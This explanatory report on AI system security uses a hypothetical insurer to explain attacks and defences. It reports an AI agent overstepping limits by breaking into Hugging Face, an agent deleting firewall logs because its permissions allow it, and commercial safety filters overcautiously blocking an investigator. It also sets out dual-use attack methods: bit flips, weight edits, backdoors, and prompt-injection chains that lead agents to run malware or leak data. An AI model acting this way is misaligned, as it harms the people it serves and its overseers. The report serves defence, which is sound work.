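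## Altering or disabling a running model

An intruder who can write to an insurer's files can change the answers its claims model gives or stop it from answering at all. This affects everyone who relies on the model, whereas an intruder who can only read the files can steal a copy but leaves the original working as before.

### What an intruder can change

The weights are the hardest part of the system to alter usefully. The system prompt is only a few paragraphs of plain text, and an intruder who can edit it could add a line exempting a certain repair firm's claims from inspection. The model would receive that line with every later request. A false sentence in a stored document would affect the model only when the application retrieves that document.

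| What the intruder changes | How long the change lasts | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in accelerator memory | Until the server next loads the weights from disk | Claims handlers, if the answers become strange |
| Weights file on disk | From the next load until someone restores a clean copy | An engineer who compares the file with a record of the original |
| Setting that tells the server which file to load | Until someone corrects it | An engineer who reads the setting, since the original file is still intact |
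| System prompt | Until someone corrects it | Staff who review changes to the application, but rarely claims handlers |
| Stored documents | Until someone corrects them | Someone who knows the original, such as the surveyor who wrote it |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Until someone restores them | Staff who know how many requests the filters usually block |

Backups can prolong the damage. If the insurer backs up its files every night and keeps each backup for a month, an intruder who goes unnoticed for five weeks will have corrupted every backup.

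### One wrong answer, three causes

Suppose a fraud ring owns a firm called Northgate Repairs. A claims handler asks the model about one of the firm's estimates, and the model incorrectly replies that Northgate is an approved contractor and recommends payment without an inspection.

The claims handler would see the same sentence on the screen whichever of three methods the ring had used. The ring could have hidden an instruction in the estimate, spent years submitting small Northgate claims that the insurer paid without inspection and later used to fine-tune the model, or hired an intruder to edit the weights.

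| | Crafted input | Poisoned training data | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Text in the estimate | Past claims that taught the model a false pattern | An intruder with write access |
| Scope | Requests that include the estimate | Every model trained on those claims, including the backups | The altered copy and any later copies of it |
| Remedy | Remove the estimate and limit what the model's answer can trigger | Remove the bad claims and repeat the fine-tuning | Restore a clean copy and shut the intruder out |

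Engineers can narrow down the cause by sending the same request to other copies of the model. A copy saved before the break-in should give the right answer if an intruder edited the weights, but not if the training data caused the error. The public model that the insurer started from predates both the insurer's training and any edit, so if it also recommends payment, the estimate is probably the cause.

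Someone has to suspect that a manipulated model's answer is wrong before the error can be caught. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could also give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, which made the errors hard for non-specialists to recognise.

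### Flipping bits in memory

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, some of which affect its value far more than others. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of the number 0.5 stored in 16 bits. Flipping the last bit changes it to 0.500488, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes it to 32,768. A single weight that large can dominate the calculations that use it.

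Rowhammer lets an attacker flip bits without permission to write to them, because rapidly accessing one row of memory cells makes electrical charge leak from the rows beside it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They hammered each of four memory banks for 30 hours and found eight bits that would flip.

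They tried four of these bits on five image-recognition models. Two were at the top of a weight's exponent, and each cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand categories. The other two were in less important places and made almost no difference. These results are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough.

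The attacker must be able to run programs on the same card as the victim, and the card's error correction must be off. The memory software must also hand freed memory straight to the next program, so that the attacker can place the victim's weights in memory that is prone to bit flips. The researchers found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. An insurer that rents a whole machine does not share its cards with other customers, but an intruder with an ordinary account on that machine could still attempt the attack.

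Two later attacks removed some of these limits. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which program owns which part of a card's memory, which gave the attacker read and write access to all of that memory. The attack then changed one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library while the library was in memory. This reduced model accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any of the weights.

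Nvidia recommends error correction, which repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in the GPUHammer tests. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block, which is more than error correction can repair. The researchers then took control of an A6000 machine with error correction on.

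### Choosing which bits to flip in a language model

Random bit flips seldom ruin a language model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small model, each flipping about three in every 10,000 bits of its main weights. The model collapsed in only 26 trials (5.2%).

An attacker who can study the weights does much better. In SBFA, Guo and colleagues scored each possible flip by how sensitive the model's error $L$ is to the weight $w$ and how far the flip would move that weight:

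$$\text{impact} = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \cdot |\Delta w|$$

The researchers ignored bit flips that would push a weight outside the normal range for its layer, because extreme values can crash the program or attract attention. A shortcut reduced the number of weights they had to score in Qwen3-14B from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

| Model | Test | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
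|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (Lin and colleagues, GPUHammer) | Recognising images | 1 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-14B (Guo and colleagues, SBFA) | Multiple-choice exam | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Guo and colleagues, SBFA) | Multiple-choice exam | 1 | 68% | 0% |

Guessing would score 25% on the exam, so a score of 0% suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. Users would notice that quickly. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes a subtler attack that uses about 50 bit flips to ruin a model's accuracy while its sentences stay fluent.

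Attackers may not need a copy of the exact model they want to damage. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flipping bits chosen on a language model also damaged image-reading models built from it, cutting their accuracy by at least half. The insurer's model is a slightly altered version of a public one, so an attacker could probably use the public version to prepare an attack on it.

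### Changing one fact

A fraud ring would gain more from a model that gives one false answer and otherwise behaves normally than from one that talks nonsense. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used between 3 and 14 bit flips to make three language models give chosen false answers to two questions, such as naming Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. Less plausible answers needed more flips and did more damage.

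The researchers describe the side effects as small, but their own comparison suggests they are larger. After the attack, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B answered 48% of trivia questions correctly. It scored 68% after a different bit-flip attack that only removed its refusals, so the untouched model probably scored at least that high. The researchers carried out the physical flips in the main memory of an older computer, not on AI hardware.

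An intruder with write access to a model's weights can change a fact it has stored directly, without using hardware faults to flip bits. One method, ROME, treats some of the model's layers as a lookup table that maps a subject to stored information about it. The intruder works out how the model represents the subject, calculates what stored information would produce the desired answer, and changes the weights that link the two.

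In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to plant false facts in Llama 3 8B. The model then gave the planted answer to 99% of questions, up from 22%. In a separate check after five edits, none of its scores on four standard benchmarks fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar result for 1,025 false medical facts, planted by changing 1.1% of a model's weights.

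More specific questions revealed damage that benchmarks missed. Mao and colleagues found that the edited Llama model kept its original answer to only 42% of questions that the edit should not have affected. When a question required combining the planted fact with others, the model also reached the matching conclusion only 21% of the time. A tester who asked the insurer's model several indirect questions about Northgate would therefore have a better chance of finding the edit than one who repeated a general benchmark.

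Researchers demonstrated all the bit-flip attacks and weight edits described here, and there is no well-documented case of a criminal using either on a deployed model. Attackers have attempted cruder changes, such as planting a request for bitcoin on a decoy Ollama server. An intruder who can rewrite a system prompt has little reason to learn how to edit weights. Some cases could have gone unrecognised, though, because a careful edit would show up only as an occasional wrong answer.

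### Checking for changes

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function there is no known practical way to make an altered file produce the original hash. The insurer can record its model's hash when it approves the file and check the file against that hash each time the server loads the weights. It has to keep the record where an intruder can't reach it, or the intruder could replace both the file and the hash.

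This check covers only the file, so it would miss a bit flipped in the accelerator's memory or the altered library in GPUBreach. It also works poorly for the document store, where staff make legitimate changes every day. The insurer needs a record of who changed each document there.

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the insurer approved, but not that the approved file was sound. If the model already had a backdoor when the insurer downloaded it, the hash would still match. Testing the downloaded file may not be enough either. Smith and Ingram cite research in which a model starts to misbehave only after its owner compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, so the insurer should test the version it runs.

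### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Without a trusted original to compare against, an inspector has to find the backdoor in the weights themselves. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that inspectors can reduce the threat but not eliminate it.

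The research teams settled on two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method, but it takes much more computing. A language model also accepts so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

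Clean models also cause false alarms. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans".

Backdoor detectors that do well in one test may fail in the next. In one round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than chance. But in a round with question-answering models, unreliable triggers lowered most detectors' scores only slightly. An unreliable trigger could still suit a fraud ring, which can submit many claims and needs only some of them to succeed.

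Newer work is more encouraging for models of moderate size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models without being given the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass such a test about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the insurer's.

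A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because some of the hidden behaviour may survive any repair. Mao and colleagues likewise found that planted facts are hard to reverse without the original weights. A clean copy of the model that an intruder can't alter is therefore more useful to the insurer than any current method of repair.

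### Stopping the model from working

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the insurer can keep its accelerators busy. On the 40-gigabyte accelerator in Kwon and colleagues' example, seven long requests would nearly fill the memory left for work in progress, and the next would have to wait. An intruder who runs a cryptominer can cause similar delays without sending any requests.

If the insurer's cloud service adds machines automatically when demand rises, the same flood produces a large bill instead of a delay. A limit on the number of machines controls the bill but brings back the delay. Limits on each user work better, unless the attacker has many accounts. Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that these limits do not depend on which model is running.

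Bit flips can also take hardware out of service. When an A6000 detects an error that it can't correct, it stops all work until someone resets it. With error correction on, the GPUThor attack caused this about once an hour, and recovery on a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker who resumed after every reset could keep the card out of use for up to a quarter of the time. The card also retires the damaged row of memory after each such error, and reports itself as defective after nine errors in one bank.

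Deleting the model is simpler. If the insurer has a separate copy, it can restore the model within half an hour over a fast connection. If not, it can download the public model again but has to repeat the fine-tuning. An outside provider that lost its only copy of a private model would have to retrain it from the beginning.

An intruder could also encrypt the files and demand payment for the key. There is little public evidence that criminals have held model weights to ransom, and a separate copy of the weights would remove most of their leverage. The insurer's document store is a better target because it changes every day, so even a recent backup is incomplete. Backups don't help if the intruder has copied the claimants' medical reports and threatens to publish them.

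## Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the insurer connects its claims model to a tool that runs short programs, so the model can check the sums in repair estimates. This makes the model an agent, meaning it can take actions through other software. A claimant hides an instruction in an estimate, the model follows it by writing a program to download and start a cryptominer, and the tool runs the program. Malware is now running on the insurer's server, although the claimant did not steal a password or exploit a programming error.

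### When a prompt leads to running code

The model failed by treating a sentence in a claimant's document as an instruction, and the application failed by running whatever the model wrote. Under the replacement test, this is an attack through the model, because the tool would have had no program to run if the model had been replaced with a fixed reply.

The answer changes if the model is swapped later, such as an hour after the attack, because the cryptominer no longer depends on the model and would keep running. The test therefore works better when applied to each step of an incident than to the incident as a whole. The attacker works through the model until the tool runs the program. After that, the insurer has an ordinary malware infection.

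Stolen secrets are hard to classify for the same reason. A hidden instruction could get an agent to copy an API key from a settings file into an email. Stealing the key this way is an attack through the model, but using it a week later is an attack on the system. By then, making the model ignore hidden instructions would not help, and the insurer would have to cancel the key.

Researchers have used text to attack widely used programming tools. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 attack on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, in which text in a code file, bug report or web page could cause the attacker's code to run. It also lists an attack in which text in a ticket from Jira, a task-tracking program, led the Cursor code editor to reveal credentials.

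### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues think "prompt injection" has become too weak a name for such attacks. They prefer "promptware", meaning a prompt, in text, images or sound, that exploits an application's language model to do what malware does. They divide a promptware attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain", which the defence company Lockheed Martin devised to describe the steps of a conventional intrusion. They apply the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below is a count from their list of cases.

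| Stage | What it means for a malicious prompt | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The instruction gets into the text that the model reads | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or standing instructions forbid, as in a jailbreak | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction stays in stored documents or in the application's memory and takes effect again later | 17 |
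| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or a payment | 36 |

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article for a general audience, describes an attack on Google Assistant that went through five stages. The researchers put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, where it stayed until the victim asked the assistant about upcoming meetings. The assistant then opened Zoom, which secretly broadcast video from the victim's camera. In another experiment, a malicious instruction in an email made an AI email assistant copy the instruction and private data into the messages it drafted, which spread the instruction to the recipients' assistants.

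Brodt and colleagues report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages, but their introduction gives at least 15 and their list of cases gives 22. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026, so the figure in the introduction may cover only the last period. No attack crossed more than five stages.

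The four-stage threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because any successful injection has an entry and a result, and nearly all of those on the list also got the model past some restriction. A four-stage attack usually adds one more stage, either lasting beyond a single conversation or spreading. The increase over time is also hard to interpret, because the cases were chosen for their prominence and a researcher gets little attention for repeating a simple attack from 2023. Most of the cases are demonstrations, so they show what real products allowed, not how often criminals carried out such attacks.

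### Whether a malicious prompt is malware

People write malicious prompts, like malware, to harm a machine's owner, but it is unclear whether a prompt counts as software. Brodt and colleagues compare a prompt to a script, a text file of commands that another program carries out. On this view, the language model carries out a prompt much as Python's interpreter carries out the instructions in a pickle file.

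The comparison has two weaknesses. First, an interpreter carries out every valid instruction, whereas a model may refuse or misinterpret one, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. Second, a malicious script can use every permission of the account that runs it, but a prompt can use only the tools connected to the model. If the insurer's model could only answer questions, no prompt could make it install a cryptominer.

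In some cases, the malware was a separate program. Attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent and on Devin, an AI programmer, used a prompt to start running code and then installed conventional malware, which carried out the rest of the attack without the model. Brodt and colleagues say the attackers used the model only to gain access. Their subtitle calls promptware a "malware delivery mechanism", which describes these cases better than calling the prompt itself malware.

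An attack on ChatGPT in October 2024 fits their argument better. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it return repeatedly to a page on GitHub for new commands. The attacker gained lasting remote control without installing a program. The remedy also resembles the usual one for malware, since the user could find and delete the planted memory. But the attack used only abilities that ChatGPT already had, and it would have stopped if the model's answers had been replaced with fixed text. It was therefore an attack through the model, although it worked like malware. Only one other case on the list, an attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, gave the attacker this kind of remote control.

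A practical objection to the analogy is that it draws attention away from what agents are allowed to do, because people who hear "malware" think of a scanner that finds and removes it. The same hidden sentence in a repair estimate could produce a wrong answer if the insurer's model has no connections to other systems, a false payment if it is connected to the payment system, or an infected server if it has a tool that runs programs. Inspecting the sentence would not reveal which, because the insurer determined that when it set up the agent.

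This warning fairly applies to the word but not to the argument behind it. Schneier and colleagues say that prompt injection can't be fixed in current language models, so defenders should assume that the first stage of an attack will succeed and work to stop a later one, including by restricting what an agent can do. Brodt and colleagues likewise consider an application safer if it lacks powerful tools, even if a malicious prompt can easily get in. Limiting permissions is also a standard precaution against ordinary malware, so the analogy need not lead anyone to rely on scanners.

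Companies are still tempted to rely on filters for suspicious prompts, because adding one doesn't take away anything their agents do. Brodt and colleagues found that all the measures that reliably prevent a stage of an attack make the application considerably less useful. For example, a company that takes away its agent's tools loses the work the agent did with them.

### A video that breaks the decoder

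Brodt and colleagues exclude attacks that corrupt a program's memory, even when the program is an AI application and the result is the same. A flaw in the inference server vLLM shows why. Suppose the insurer also used a model that analyses videos of flood damage, and let claimants submit links to their videos. The server would have to download each video and decode the compressed file into pictures before the model could process it.

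NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes two weaknesses that an attacker could combine to take over a server running vLLM. The first was that when vLLM received an invalid image, it sent back an error message containing an address in its own memory. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is, and a wrong guess often crashes the program. The leaked address cut the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then use a malicious video to exploit the second weakness.

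The other weakness was in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, which can form part of a video. A specially made file caused the decoder to write past the end of the memory set aside for the picture. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that this could overwrite data controlling what the program did next, letting the attacker run commands on the server. The flaw was in other people's code that vLLM used, and it already had its own entry in the CVE list, numbered for 2025.

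The failure was in the video decoder. The damage happens before the model receives the pictures, so the attack would work just as well if the model returned fixed text. It is therefore an attack on the system, although it arrives in the same way as any prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) states that only servers running a video model were affected. This is because other servers did not need to decode videos, and it does not make the model part of the attack.

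Classifying this case requires a decision about where the model begins. The decoder, which turns a video into numbers, belongs with the software around the model, because film players and web services also use it and its maintainers can correct it without retraining anything. Someone could instead count decoding as part of the model. The replacement program would then skip it, the attack would fail, and the test would give the opposite result.

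An altered photograph of flood damage is a valid file that the decoder handles correctly but the model misjudges. The malicious video is an invalid file that exploits a fault in the decoder, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A claimant could submit both through the same form, and a claims handler might see nothing odd about either. A filter that looks for deceptive pictures would be a poor defence against the video, because the filter has to decode a file before it can examine it. If it used the same faulty decoder, it would give an attacker another way into the system.

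GitLab's advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A standard vLLM installation had no login, and setting an API key did not always help because one route into the server processed the content before checking the key. The flaw was present from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Installing the update protected the server from this attack, however the video was made.

### A connector that leaked its users' logins

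Many companies let AI assistants operate software by running an MCP server, a connector that follows a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Mittwald, a German web hosting company, offered one so that customers could manage their sites by giving instructions to an assistant. In late October 2026, an intruder broke in through the connector.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the company's timeline. The intruder first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days acting like an ordinary customer and creating test accounts. On 27 October the intruder registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the connector off. By then the intruder had compromised 56 customer projects.

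An intruder read customers' session tokens. No passwords leaked, but each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, so strong passwords did not protect customers.

Based on what Mittwald has disclosed, the break-in was an attack on the system, because the failure was in the company's connector rather than in a model. The connector was separate from the assistants that customers attached to it. It held the tokens, and the intruder could have read them even if every assistant had returned the same fixed text.

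This classification is provisional because Mittwald had not explained the flaw by mid-November. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that it was unclear whether the error was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source software for building connectors. According to the timeline, the intruder also tried "simple injections" before finding a way in, which could mean injections into a database or into a prompt. The classification could change if an assistant turned out to have played a part.

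Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the intruder used AI tools, because only seconds passed between logged steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can also work that fast, and KIberblick reports that the company could not clearly tell the two apart. This does not affect the classification, because a leaking connector is equally open to a person, a script and an AI.

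David (2026) argues in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that the lesson predates AI and that companies should treat connectors like any other programming interface. The second attack on Mittwald, on the night before 12 November, supports this view because the attackers exploited a flaw in the company's public website that had nothing to do with assistants.

The connector's purpose may still have made the damage worse. An assistant is most useful if it can do everything its user can do, so developers have a reason to give connectors broad rights. In another case that month, Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, had such a connector in its test environment, with full administrator rights over a cluster and no login. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that compromised machine accounts later gave access to parts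 of the live service, and that the attacker queried a customer database. The missing login would have been a serious mistake in any software, but an intruder would have gained much less access if the connector had had fewer rights.

Connectors can also carry attacks through the model. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server got an agent to hand over its conversation history. The agent's owner had connected it to a tool that belonged to the attacker, and the model followed the text the tool returned. The theft would have failed if fixed text had replaced the model. An attack on an MCP server can therefore be of a different kind from an attack by one, so reporting only that an attack "involved MCP" doesn't show which one happened.

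### An intruder that is itself an AI

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model library, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion.

The agent got in with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets people upload, and this one made them run code in two ways, through a loader script and through a configuration template. From the server that processed it, the agent gained control of the underlying machine and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and clusters. It used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

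Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and checked that its published software was clean. When it made the announcement, it was still assessing whether the intruder had accessed customer or partner data.

The company logged more than 17,000 actions by the agent. *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (The News International, 2026) later put the number at about 17,600 over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. A script could act faster, so the evidence for an AI does not rest on speed alone. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing.

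The replacement test is easy to misapply here because the incident involved models on both sides. The test concerns the victim's model, so it doesn't matter that replacing the intruder's model with fixed text would have stopped the attack. Hugging Face's dataset-processing software failed by running code from a stranger's upload, and it would have done so even if all the models on the site had returned fixed text, so this was an attack on the system.

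The terms "malware" and "unauthorised access" also apply without much difficulty. The code in the dataset was malware and the access was unauthorised, whether they were the work of a person or a program. Criminal law is harder to apply, since an offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on a person's intent and knowledge. If an AI broke in without instructions, a court would have to consider what the people running it had intended and known.

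An AI can also be an intruder when someone turns the victim's own agent against the victim, as the claimant did to the insurer with a hidden instruction. The instruction would have had no effect if the insurer's model had been replaced with fixed text, so this was an attack through the model. Calling both incidents "AI attacks" would hide the most useful difference between them, which is the fix each one needs. Hugging Face had to close the routes by which its servers ran strangers' code, and the insurer has to reconsider what it lets its agent do.

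A defence designed for the other kind of attack also hindered Hugging Face's response. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The filters may well stop some people from getting help with an attack, but here they slowed down the victim when the intruder was already inside.

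### For and against merging the categories

The categories are worth keeping apart mainly because they lead to different repairs. vLLM's maintainers fixed the video flaw with an update, and Mittwald stopped the token theft by switching off one connector, neither of which required changing a model. Schneier and colleagues do not expect a comparable fix for prompt injection. A company that treated all four cases as "AI security" might buy a prompt filter, which would not have stopped the connector from leaking.

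Separate categories also make it harder to present an ordinary security lapse as an unavoidable new danger. After the Mittwald breach, Meyer wrote that AI attacks would become more frequent. He may be right, but customers also need to know why the connector exposed their tokens, which the attacker's speed doesn't explain.

The case for merging the categories starts with how attackers behave. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Wiz's decoy AI gateways and connectors recorded credential theft, cryptomining, attempts to run commands and prompt injection. An attacker who tries all of these on the same machine has no reason to care which category succeeds, so a defender who watches for only one may miss the others.

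A company may also divide its staff the same way as the categories, with AI specialists testing whether the model obeys hidden instructions and a security team checking the servers and accounts. Each team could reasonably assume the other has reviewed the tool that runs the model's programs. Brodt and colleagues say that AI researchers and security specialists have also used different vocabularies. They offer the seven stages as a shared vocabulary, but admit that attackers may skip or combine stages.

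Merging the two categories would make these cases easier to classify, but it would lose information needed for repairs. The single category "promptware", for example, covers an attack from the first hidden sentence to the stolen data, but it excludes memory corruption because the prompt and the model play no part in such an attack. Its boundary therefore falls in much the same place as the line between the two categories.

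It is better to investigate each incident as a whole and classify its steps separately. The insurer's staff could record that the claimant's instruction took effect through the model, and that the cryptominer was then an ordinary infection. One team would handle both steps but apply a different remedy to each. Retraining might make the model obey hidden instructions less often, but the insurer could disconnect the tool the same afternoon.

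## Defences and whether ordinary computer security is enough

The insurer's security team has protected ordinary servers for years and might reasonably ask whether an AI system needs anything more. The argument that it doesn't has three premises:

1. Intrusions into AI systems exploit ordinary flaws.
2. Known controls stop ordinary flaws.
3. Nothing about AI models defeats those controls or demands stronger ones.

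If all three are true, ordinary computer security is enough to keep intruders out. The argument does not cover jailbreaks and other attacks through the model.

### Whether the flaws are ordinary

Strangers could run jobs on open Ray clusters because nobody had required a login. The LiteLLM intruders used exposed credentials, and the React2Keys attackers used a website flaw that already had a fix. Yang and colleagues describe the usual risks to AI software as "mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". They see the amount of unmonitored software with these flaws as the new development.

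*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that seem to contradict this. In a dataset of 500 attacks based on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% its data and only 11.2% the deployment. If real intrusions followed the same pattern, a team that concentrated on servers and accounts would be protecting the wrong things.

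The 11.2% probably reflects what researchers collect more than how criminals get in. The dataset records "adversarial attacks", a term that usually means attacks designed for machine learning, and ATLAS includes laboratory demonstrations. A thief who runs up a bill on a stolen key may never appear in such a collection. Krawczyk and colleagues found a similar gap in AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, which does not currently cover deployment or operation and had only ten public incident reports.

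Agents are a better counterexample to the first premise, that intrusions start with ordinary security failures. An insurer's agent could install a cryptominer because it followed an instruction hidden in a repair estimate, even with every password and patch in place. The premise is true of most known intrusions, but it will become less true as companies connect more models to tools that let them act.

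### How the known controls work

Authentication makes a server check who is sending a request. A login would have kept strangers off the open Ollama servers and stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting jobs. The check has to come before the server does anything else with the request, as the vLLM video flaw showed. The server also has to repeat the check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's tools can keep using the old approval.

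Network isolation stops most attackers from attempting an attack. A firewall checks each connection against a list of permitted ones and drops any that aren't on it. The insurer's inference server needs to accept connections only from the gateway and the few people who maintain the server. A reported flaw in Ollama had no fix for more than a year, and isolation would have protected an Ollama server during that time. Isolation does less against someone already inside the network, as Wiz's researchers showed at SAP.

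A program can avoid storing a permanent secret by proving its identity to an issuing service and receiving a key that expires after perhaps an hour. An intruder used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after someone accidentally published it, and a key that lasted one day would have expired by then. A short lifetime would not stop faster attackers, and Lee cites a criminal campaign in which attackers first exploited a credential after nine minutes. Malware that stays on the gateway could also request a new key every hour. The key's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime. Cursor's key for Fireworks gave access to records that contained other credentials, so a key with narrower permissions might have ended that attack early.

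A spending cap makes a provider refuse requests once an account's charges reach a set amount. The insurer's gateway can limit each claims handler's virtual key, but a thief who copies the real key can bypass those limits by sending requests straight to the outside provider, so the insurer also needs a cap on its provider account. A cap of $1,000 a day would have reduced the hypothetical theft of $187,500 a day to $1,000. A budget alert that only sends an email is much weaker, because it may go unread until morning. A thief with an administrator's cloud login may be able to raise the cap.

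Pinning protected many LiteLLM users in March, but not projects that had pinned Trivy by its tag. A safer pin specifies the hash of the package's contents. A publisher can also digitally sign a package with a private key so that anyone can check that the package came from someone with that key, but LiteLLM's October malware would have passed this check.

Waiting a week before installing new releases would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, which lasted only hours. But waiting is dangerous when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cyber security chiefs of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urge companies to patch faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The insurer could delay routine releases and install urgent fixes immediately,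 but it would have to judge which releases were urgent, and an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

Sandboxed loading opens an untrusted file in a compartment that has no network connection, stored credentials or access to other files. A key-stealing program in a pickle file could neither find keys there nor send them out. The insurer could convert the model to SafeTensors inside the compartment and take out only the converted weights. The compartment has to be hard to break out of, because the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face got from the dataset server to the machine underneath.

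A firewall can limit a machine's outgoing connections to a list of approved addresses. The insurer's gateway has to reach the outside provider and a few other services. Such a list could have blocked the March malware's upload. It would not have stopped the credential harvester sent to the InferD decoy, because the harvester did not need to open its own outgoing connection to return the keys.

Logging can show that an intruder is present and what they have done, but it doesn't stop them. Mittwald's intruder was active for two weeks before the company noticed. An intruder who can edit a log can remove the evidence, so the insurer should keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log also needs protection from agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates. A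 malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

Companies may also find it hard to tell how well their monitoring works. Lee trained a program to find malicious sessions in simulated records of a model provider's traffic, where about 98% of sessions were harmless. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.993 against the true answers but 0.313 against the incomplete and sometimes wrong labels that a real company would have. A company that relied on its own labels might therefore discard a good detector. The simulation can't show how the program would perform on real traffic.

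### Which controls also help against attacks through the model

| Control | Against an intruder | Against an attack through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Keeps out people without a login | Lets the operator ban a jailbreaker, but does nothing about text hidden in a document |
| Network isolation | Keeps strangers away from the server | Limits which machines a misled agent can reach |
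| Short-lived, narrow keys | Make a stolen key less useful | Limit what a misled agent can do |
| Spending caps | Limit the cost of a stolen key | Limit costly inputs and, to some extent, distillation |
| Pinned and signed packages | Block many tampered releases | No help |
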